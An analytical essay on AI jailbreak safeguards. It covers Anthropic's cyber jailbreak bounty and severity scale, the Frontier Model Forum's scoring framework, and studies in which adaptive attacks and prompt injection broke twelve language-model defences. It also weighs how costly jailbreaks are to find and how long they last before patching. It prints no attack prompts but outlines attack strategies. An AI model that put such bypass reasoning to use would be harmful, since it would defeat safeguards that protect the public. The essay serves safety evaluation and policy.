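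Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they are "extraordinarily strong". The Record reports that CAISI endorsed the result. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the directive. If its researchers considered the original safeguards that strong, the department presumably based the suspension on something other than the safeguards' general quality.

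### A bounty for cyber jailbreaks

Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne for reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, and said it was setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. Researchers submit potential jailbreaks they have discovered to the programme, and Anthropic reviews them. The company's weapons bounties, by contrast, gave participants a fixed set of questions and a pass mark, so a result such as "six of eight" had a definite meaning.

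This approach suits cybersecurity, where Anthropic could hardly list every dangerous task in advance, and it might catch bypasses that no list of questions would reveal. But it will probably produce less evidence about robustness, because reports don't show how many people tried and failed, or for how long, unless Anthropic collects that information separately. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published any results.

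*Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")*, a post on the Spanish security blog El lado del mal, welcomes the programme and its accompanying severity scale. It sees the programme as a sign that companies now take jailbreaks seriously as security flaws. It also observes that many papers on jailbreaks measure impact only by running an attack against a standard set of blocked prompts, which reveals little about the harm an attacker could do.

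### Anthropic's scale from 0 to 4

Anthropic calls its draft the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS. The levels run from CJS-0, which is merely informational, through low, medium and high to CJS-4, critical. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores to get the level:

- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has
- breadth, or how many different targets and tasks the same technique works on
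- ease of weaponization, or how little skill and effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique

The second axis, breadth, grades universality by degree, whereas the contests treated it as a yes-or-no question. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero, and one that works on several unrelated kinds of attack scores much higher. This partly addresses Willison's complaint about the 2024 bounty, because a partial bypass now gets its own grade.

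Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. One way to see why it adds the scores is to treat the expected harm H as a product of four factors, one for each axis:

H = g × b × w × d

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, log H = log g + log b + log w + log d, so adding scores is reasonable if each point stands for roughly the same multiple of harm. If one point meant three times the harm, a jailbreak with three more points would be 27 times as harmful. If the attacker gains nothing, g = 0 and the harm is zero regardless of the other factors, but the sum would still include the points from the other three axes. Anthropic's draft handles this case with a separate rule that stops the scoring and assigns CJS-0 when capability gain is zero.

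The company illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw that month would have given an attacker a large advantage, assuming no other tool could find it. A model that did the same today would give an attacker no advantage, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

By this rule, and on Anthropic's evidence about other models, the Amazon technique would be CJS-0. Notably, Anthropic proposed the scale just after its own model had been suspended over that jailbreak. The principle is still a good one, since a bypass that helps nobody is a poor reason to withdraw a model. Yet the score depends on which outputs the assessor looks at. The technique adds nothing on the known flaws in the report, but its gain on harder code is unknown until somebody tests it.

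An assessor may raise the calculated level but not lower it, so a company cannot reduce a result after the calculation, although it can still influence the four scores that go into it. A novel and critical flaw in widely used software could justify a higher level, even if the technique that found it was narrow or unreliable. So could a jailbreak that will take a long time to fix.

### The Frontier Model Forum's draft

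In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released Version 1.0 of a similar framework for the whole industry. The framework's scale, like Anthropic's, covers cyber jailbreaks but not weapons. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Tom's Hardware found the two documents strikingly similar but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write the forum's.

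The forum's framework has four dimensions, each scored from 0 to 3. The first two measure how serious a jailbreak is, and the last two measure how likely attackers are to use it.

| Dimension | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | nothing beyond existing models and tools | about what the model could do without safeguards |
| Capability scope | one specific action or target | at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack, without redesign |
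| Ease of deployment | an expert has to steer the model throughout | a novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | needs large spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | anyone can look it up |

Two invented cases show how the scores work. In the first, an attacker gets a guarded model to perform one task against one target as well as it would without safeguards. The technique fails on everything else, an expert has to guide every step, and finding it took a lot of computing. In the second, one technique gets the model to carry out several unrelated kinds of attack, again as well as it would without safeguards. A novice can use it with little effort, although finding it took just as much computing.

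| | Narrow jailbreak | Universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 3 | 3 |
| Capability scope | 0 | 3 |
| Ease of deployment | 0 | 3 |
| Ease of discovery | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 3 out of 12 | 9 out of 12 |

If someone posts the universal technique online, its discovery score rises from 0 to 3 and its total to 12. This reflects the judgement that publication makes a jailbreak far more dangerous. Anthropic's forecast for its weapons classifiers was based on the same judgement and allowed for a public universal jailbreak on one day in five to ten.

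The forum then limits the rating by capability gain, which Tom's Hardware describes as both a floor and a ceiling for the rest. A well-known jailbreak of an old, weak model that works on every task and that any novice can use would score 3 on each of the last three dimensions and 0 on capability gain. Its total would be 9, the same as for the universal jailbreak above, but the ceiling would keep its rating down because the weak model does nothing an attacker couldn't already do. The floor presumably keeps people from dismissing a narrow jailbreak that unlocks something dangerous.

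The forum still expects companies to handle cases that score zero through their usage policies and the ordinary ratings for software flaws.

On the capability-gain dimension, a score of zero is based on a comparison with existing tools, while a score of three is based on a comparison with the same model without safeguards. The scale makes sense for the most capable models, where these two baselines are far apart. With an old model, the same jailbreak can fit both scores, since it may restore everything the model could do and still add nothing to what is available elsewhere. The ceiling suggests that the forum wants the comparison with existing tools to take precedence, and the final version should probably make that explicit.

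### Objections to both scales

Both scales measure harm against what is already available, so weak safeguards at one company lower the severity rating of jailbreaks at another. Tom's Hardware gives the example of an attack that floods a website with traffic. A jailbreak that provides one may score zero because criminals can already buy such attacks or get help from other language models with fewer safeguards. FAR.AI found universal cyber jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 for $24 each. Anything Grok can do after such a jailbreak is arguably available to everyone, so a complete failure of Claude's classifiers would count as serious only to the extent that Claude can do more than Grok.

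Comparing a jailbroken model with other available models is the right way to measure the extra harm from a jailbreak, which a government should want to know when deciding whether to suspend a model. But it doesn't measure whether a classifier works, because an attacker could defeat a safeguard on every request and the jailbreak would still get the lowest rating if a rival's model were equally capable and had no safeguard. Anyone who uses these ratings to judge the strength of classifiers would need to record separately how much of the forbidden material the attacker obtained and how long it took.

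Keeping a jailbreak secret also lowers its rating. Under Anthropic's scale, a technique scores zero for discoverability if finding it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Treating a secret jailbreak as less urgent is reasonable, but the rule assumes that nobody else has found it. Someone else may discover the same technique independently without the company knowing. The rule also means that publishing a jailbreak raises its official severity, which a company could use to argue for strict non-disclosure terms.

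Barton-Cooper and Gleave object to such terms, and to developers grading jailbreaks of their own models by criteria that outsiders cannot see. Published scales partly address the second objection, because researchers can now argue that a finding deserves a 2 where the company gave it a 1. But the company still runs the tests that determine capability gain, often on a model that outsiders can't use without safeguards. Members of the forum will also rate their own products on a scale that their association wrote.

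The forum advises against relying on Version 1.0 yet. It plans to test the framework on different jailbreaks and has invited public comments. Tom's Hardware and Kumari, in *Explained*, both give the deadline as 21 December 2026. A useful trial would have several independent teams score the same jailbreaks, since a common scale is of little use if a company and a government can score the same report three levels apart.

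Even close agreement on scores would not settle when the government should act. Anthropic has promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to tell them about significant jailbreaks. In August, Semafor's *View* reported that the White House had discussed its own framework for evaluating the cyber risks of advanced models with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not plan to publish the details. The government is asking companies to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. Some secrecy is sensible where the tests would reveal offensive techniques, but that reason does not apply to the threshold for a suspension. Until the threshold is published, a company cannot know whether another narrow bypass would take its model off the market.

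## Whether deployed classifiers belong with broken academic defences

Based on the three studies of image defences, a new defence would have about a 6% to 9% chance of holding up, if it belonged in the same reference class. The last study appeared in 2020, and none covered language models. In 2025 some of the same researchers tested language model defences in the same way and broke all the ones they tested. Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers have a more complicated record, and how bad it looks depends mostly on what counts as a break.

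### Twelve language-model defences, none of which held

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 well-known defences one at a time. The inventors of most had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Nasr and colleagues tailored automated attacks to each defence, allowed themselves plenty of computing power, and checked by hand that successful attacks had not just fooled the grader.

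| Type of defence | Number tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | 3 | over 95% for all three |
| Training the model on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters | 4 | about 90% or more for three, 71% for the fourth |
| Hidden checks that the attacker is not supposed to know about | 2 | 95% for one, every case tested for the other |

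Only two of the 12 defences are against jailbreaks. The other ten are against prompt injection aimed at the model's own user, such as through an email or web page. Prompt injection is arguably harder to filter, because the hidden instruction may only ask the model to send a friendly email. Nasr and colleagues observe that filters could not catch many of the successful injections without also blocking a lot more harmless text. A weapons classifier, by contrast, can screen for content that is dangerous regardless of who asks for it.

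Of the 12 defences, the four filters are the most similar to classifier safeguards. Three are small models of an older type, one with 86 million parameters, whereas Anthropic built its recent classifiers from Claude Haiku 4.5. Wei and colleagues would have expected such small filters to fail. The fourth, Google's Model Armor, is a commercial product. The 12 did not include Anthropic's or OpenAI's classifiers, although Nasr and colleagues include two OpenAI employees and one from Anthropic.

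The researchers also ran a contest in which over 500 participants tried to hijack AI agents doing office tasks. It covered ten models and five of the defences. The researchers hid the models' names and did not tell participants that a defence might be running. They paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge and split another $14,600 among the seven highest scorers.

Nasr and colleagues compared people with an automated search in 29 scenarios. In each scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. But only three people attempted all 29, and the best of them succeeded in 75%. Under the rule of Anthropic's demo, which required one person or team to pass every level, nobody would have won the contest.

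### How the choice of class changes the odds

Adding these 12 failures to the image record gives 44 defences, of which two held. Laplace's rule then gives the next defence a 3 in 46 chance of holding, or about 6.5%. If image defences are irrelevant, the 12 alone give 1 in 14, or 7%. The four filters and the three neural-network detectors from 2017 give 1 in 9, or 11%. The two jailbreak defences alone give 1 in 4.

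The estimate rises as the class gets closer to a modern jailbreak classifier, but only because fewer cases are left. With only two cases, both failures, the estimate depends almost entirely on prior belief, so the rise is not evidence that jailbreak defences are unusually strong.

The 12 are also not a random sample. Nasr and colleagues left out a family of defences in which an agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text, because their attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They note that such defences suit only some tasks and make the agent less useful. Leaving them out makes sense in a paper about how to test defences, but "12 out of 12" therefore overstates how often defences fail.

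A larger difficulty is that these odds concern whether a defence holds, which academic studies such as that of Tramèr and colleagues judged against the inventors' claims. The two image defences that survived had claimed little. Anthropic's claims are also modest. It never promised to stop every harmful answer, and it allowed for a public universal jailbreak on one day in five to ten. Its deployed classifiers have so far held by the academic standard, because nobody has shown that they do worse than Anthropic said they would. A company that claimed little enough could meet this standard with a weak classifier, so the challenges need one that does not depend on the company's claims.

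### The challenges side by side

Each figure below comes from the company that ran the contest. Anthropic's are mainly from Sharma and colleagues, Cunningham and colleagues, and the Anthropic safeguards report, while OpenAI's are from the published rules.

| Challenge | System and entry | Feedback | Test for a universal jailbreak | Effort | Outcome | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic bounty, 2024 | prototype, invited | which answers passed, usually one resubmission | ten of ten questions at half detail | about 4,720 hours | none universal, many partial | full paper, some design details withheld |
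| Anthropic demo, February 2025 | demo system, open to all | automatic grading, dozens of retries | eight of eight, a pass mark for each | 3,700 hours, or over 10,000 counting everyone | four full passes, one universal | scores and winners' names |
| Anthropic input and output classifiers | reached production, invited | broadly as in 2024 | eight of eight at half detail | 695,000 queries | four universal | counts only |
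| Anthropic exchange classifier | reached production, invited | broadly as in 2024 | eight of eight at half detail | 226,000 queries | one universal | counts only |
| Anthropic two-stage cascade | reached production, invited | practice questions with marking schemes | eight of eight at half detail | 569,000 queries | none in the bounty, some by outside experts | counts, but no figures for the experts |
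| Anthropic probe and classifier | trial on live traffic, invited | practice questions with marking schemes | eight of eight at half detail | 198,000 queries, 1,736 hours | none universal, one high-risk | counts only |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 | deployed, by invitation or application | unpublished | one prompt, ten of ten questions | unpublished | unpublished | rules only |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | deployed, by invitation or application | unpublished | one prompt, five of five questions | unpublished | unpublished | rules only |
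| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 onwards | deployed, private | unpublished | universal jailbreak, details unpublished | unpublished | unpublished | announcement only |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 cyber reports | deployed, through HackerOne | unpublished | no fixed questions | unpublished | unpublished | severity scale only |

The demo is the only contest with fixed questions that anyone could enter, but it tested classifiers that Anthropic never deployed. Contests on deployed systems have all been private or have published almost nothing. By contrast, researchers who invent an academic defence usually publish it, and others then study it and publish what they find.

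### Four meanings of "broken"

The table covers 11 systems, counting each of OpenAI's four models separately. The count below also includes breaks by outside experts and by UK AISI, because attackers can break a system without entering a contest.

| What counts as broken | Known breaks | No break reported | Cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any harmful answer | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| A universal jailbreak at half detail | 8 | 3 | 0 |
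| A universal jailbreak at full detail | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| A public universal jailbreak that still works after patching | 0 | 6 | 5 |

Fable 5 is the only doubtful case under the first definition, because Anthropic maintains that the output in the Amazon report was harmless. This definition is the closest to what Willison wanted the contests to measure, but it counts one alarming paragraph the same as a complete weapons manual.

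The second count includes four Anthropic systems and four from OpenAI. Contest participants broke Anthropic's demo, launch classifiers and exchange classifier, and the experts outside the bounty broke the cascade. Davies names ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 among the systems his UK AISI team worked on, and says the team has jailbroken every model it tried to test. UK AISI later found universal cyber jailbreaks of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI did not publish scores against the half-detail threshold, so the OpenAI cases are less certain than the Anthropic ones, and the last two concern only cyberattacks.

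No universal jailbreak is known for the 2024 prototype, the probe system or Fable 5. The prototype is a borderline case because the reported jailbreak succeeded through a programming error. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic says it recognises "jailbreaks due to infrastructure failures as legitimate vulnerabilities". If that rule applied to the 2024 jailbreak, the count would probably rise to nine.

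Under the third definition, only GPT-5.6 Sol was clearly broken, because UK AISI's jailbreaks appeared to leave its cyber abilities intact. Three other systems were probably broken too. UK AISI reports that its universal jailbreaks extract answers nearly as accurate as an unguarded model's. It does not name the systems, but they presumably include ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. Cunningham and colleagues disclose the experts' jailbreaks of the cascade in a footnote to a sentence about fully detailed answers, so those jailbreaks may have produced fully detailed answers as well. Nobody has published measurements that would settle whether the remaining four were broken.

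There are no known breaks by the fourth definition. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it knew of no public universal jailbreak of its deployed classifiers since May 2025. FAR.AI's July test, which used mostly published techniques, found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The five systems in the last column are the two that Anthropic never deployed, the probe system, which had just finished its trial, and the two older OpenAI models, for which no comparable evidence is public.

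Depending on the definition, the same 11 systems are nearly all broken, mostly broken, mostly unmeasured or not known to be broken. People who agree on every fact in the table may therefore still disagree about whether the classifiers work. The academic studies come closest to the first definition, since they count success on each task separately without testing whether one strategy works on every task. Anthropic's safety argument relies on the fourth definition.

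### The case for one class

The principle behind this view comes from Nasr and colleagues, who argue that a defence cannot be considered robust if any adaptive attack defeats it. They do not apply it to Anthropic's or OpenAI's classifiers, but the challenge results fit it well. Skilled people who kept working on a system usually bypassed its safeguards, and outside experts beat even the cascade, which no bounty participant did.

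The contests that ended without a universal jailbreak were too small to contradict this pattern. Their lower bounds on the effort required, roughly 1,600 collective hours for the 2024 prototype and 580 for the probe system, are weak evidence of what a determined group could do in a year.

Deployed classifiers also share a weakness with the broken academic defences, because they are neural networks that learn from examples, and attackers look for inputs unlike those examples. Nasr and colleagues fooled language models and their filters together, much as Carlini and Wagner had done with images, and found that stacking more filters did not solve the problem in their tests.

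This argument is flawed because it can explain any result, blaming a weak classifier when someone finds a jailbreak and a lack of effort when nobody does. Fable 5 is a difficult case for it, because UK AISI and the other testers found no universal cyber jailbreak before its launch. This appears to be the first publicly known exception to UK AISI's record of breaking everything it tested, though the account is Anthropic's and omits how long UK AISI spent.

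A defender of the one-class view could fix this by setting a time limit in advance. He might predict, for example, that a team with UK AISI's skill and access will find a universal jailbreak of any new classifier within 500 hours. If several systems then survived 500 hours each, he would have to give up the claim or raise the limit substantially. If the limit rose far enough, the extra effort needed to break deployed classifiers would matter more than the fact that they, like the academic defences, can be broken.

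### The case for separate classes

Anthropic makes most of this case in its safeguards report, and OpenAI makes a similar argument in its system cards. The British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* also describes "huge strides" in safeguards, although UK AISI has had successes against them.

In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, the automated search typically first succeeded after 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defence. Bounty participants sent Anthropic's launch classifiers about 53,000 queries for every high-risk vulnerability they found. They sent the probe system 198,000 queries and found only one. The comparison overstates Anthropic's advantage, because a high-risk vulnerability has to work on at least six questions while the search needed to succeed at just one task, and because the academic figures leave out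 failed searches. Still, a gap of a thousandfold or more is hard to explain by counting methods alone.

The best reply is that somebody has to pay this cost only once. Based on reported discovery times, and at $200 an hour, finding a universal jailbreak would cost about $5,400 on average for Anthropic's launch classifiers and $20,000 for the exchange classifier. An organised group could easily afford either. Anthropic's bounty is meant to outbid such buyers. In May 2025 it paid up to $26,000, which by Anthropic's calculation is $520 an hour for a jailbreak that takes 50 hours. The company acknowledges that the bounty would stop working if universal jailbreaks were worth more elsewhere, and planned to watch black markets for signs of this.

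Many of the jailbreaks that got past Anthropic's classifiers also made Claude's answers worse, whereas an attacker who breaks an image defence gets the misclassification they wanted.

However, Anthropic thinks the demo's low scores are probably due largely to participants moving on as soon as they passed, and neither UK AISI's jailbreaks nor the best one from OpenAI's automated search caused much degradation. Degradation seems to depend on the jailbreak and the subject, so the next jailbreak may not cause it.

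An academic defence usually doesn't change after publication, so one good attack can defeat it for good, whereas a company can retrain a deployed classifier, and a jailbreak may stop working within days. Anthropic argues that this also limits jailbreaks attackers find themselves. To get lasting help from one, an attacker would have to find it well before bounty hunters, researchers and people who post jailbreaks online, because the company starts fixing a jailbreak once it learns of it.

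But an attacker may need a working jailbreak only once. Suppose each public jailbreak works for ten days, and the gap before the next one varies at random around an average of 90 days. Jailbreaks are then available one day in ten, which is consistent with Anthropic's forecast. An attacker who starts a 90-day project on a random day has a 10% chance of finding a working jailbreak immediately. If none is available that day, there is a 63% chance (1 − e⁻¹) that one appears before the project ends. The overall chance of getting a working jailbreak during the project is therefore about 67%, much higher than the 10% chance on any given day.

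Whether ten days would be enough depends on the attacker. The novice in Anthropic's main scenario would lose access partway through his project, but the patch would hardly affect an expert who already knows which three pieces of information he lacks.

Academic attackers can try as often as they like, whereas an ordinary user who triggered as many flags as UK AISI did would probably be banned. Nasr and colleagues did not set out to measure the protection that monitoring and bans provide.

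Bans also deter the people who would publish a break. Security researchers may lose accounts they need for work, while criminals can plan for bans. Researchers can join a bounty instead, but only by signing a non-disclosure agreement such as OpenAI's. Outside a bounty, they face the lack of safe reporting channels that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe.

As a result, the public record of breaks is less complete for deployed classifiers than for academic defences. A researcher who breaks an academic defence can publish a paper about it, while someone who breaks a deployed classifier often has good reasons to keep quiet. If each universal jailbreak had a one in ten chance of becoming public, five could exist and outsiders would still see none 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Anthropic can fairly answer that an unpublished jailbreak is no use to a novice searching the internet, but this addresses only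 the fourth definition of "broken", not the other three.

An attacker on a live service cannot read the classifier's parameters or see its scores, and Sharma and colleagues deliberately omitted some details of their system for security. Nasr and colleagues instead follow the rule from cryptography that the attacker knows the design, and they gave their automated search the filters' confidence scores.

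Their results suggest that secrecy helps, but not much. One of the defences with a hidden check runs the model a second time with a different task and looks for suspicious repetition. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about this check and 95% when the attacker knew everything about it. Contest participants did not know which defences they faced, if any, and collectively beat all 29 scenarios. The clearest evidence for secrecy is the gap between UK AISI's and FAR.AI's results on GPT-5.6 Sol, though inside access was not the only difference between those tests.

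### A bypass probably exists, but its price is unknown

Nobody in this dispute claims that the classifiers are unbreakable. Cunningham and colleagues, who built Anthropic's, start from the premise that "no defenses are perfectly robust", and OpenAI also thinks some universal jailbreaks are likely to exist for any model. One could therefore hold a middle position, that the academic record is a good guide to whether a bypass exists but a poor guide to how much effort it takes, how good the resulting answers are and how long it keeps working.

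Davies comes closest to holding this middle position. He told his audience that defenders had made real progress but were "a long way from cracking it", because his team had answered each improvement with more sophisticated attacks. Nasr and colleagues say they studied whether defences work, not how hard they are to break, so their findings are also compatible with the middle position.

Eight of the 11 systems have had a universal jailbreak, which supports the position that deployed classifiers can be broken as academic defences were. The position would be hard to defend if systems like Fable 5 kept withstanding skilled attackers year after year.

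The academic record is least useful for predicting how long a jailbreak will take. Publicly reported times for finding universal jailbreaks range from ten minutes to 100 hours, a factor of 600, although the shortest used an attack that was already public and different people did the work. Davies reports that his team jailbroke one model in about five hours on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. Between companies, he found a range from about 30 minutes to five hours. A government cannot use a single base rate for all of these to decide which model to worry about. Davies credits the companies' investment in particular safeguards for most of the improvement, so asking how much a company has invested in safeguards for a given subject would be more useful.

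The middle position goes a little too far, however, if it means that the academic defences are worthless as obstacles. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defence, and 0.4% succeeded with the hidden-check defence. That is 28 times fewer, although the defence is described as broken in the literature. Anthropic's 2024 prototype, which became the basis of a product, also reduced the success rate of a sample of contest prompts by a factor of 28, from about 14% to 0.5%.

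The match is partly luck. The same academic defence made no useful difference to GPT-5 in its low-effort setting, where the success rate went from 1.9% to 2.4%. The Anthropic figures come from replaying old prompts, and the tasks were unrelated. But the match shows that an attack can eventually succeed against a defence that stops most attempts, and that academic papers may contain evidence about the effort an attack takes even when their main finding is that every defence was broken. Academic results would be more informative about deployed systems if researchers reported the hours and attempts behind each break.

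How long a jailbreak keeps working matters as much as how long it takes to find, because the attacker wants lasting access. If an attacker spends H hours finding a jailbreak and the company fixes it after D days, each day of access takes H/D hours of work. For a jailbreak that takes 30 hours to find, that is half an hour per day if it lasts 60 days, and 30 hours per day if the company fixes it in one day. By fixing jailbreaks faster, a company could therefore make each day of access take 60 times as much work without improving the classifier's resistance to new attacks.

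The formula's weak point is its assumption that the company finds out about the jailbreak. A group that keeps a jailbreak secret and uses it sparingly could have a very large D. Academic studies cannot provide D, because nobody patches a published defence during the attack. The companies could, but Anthropic has not published its repair times.
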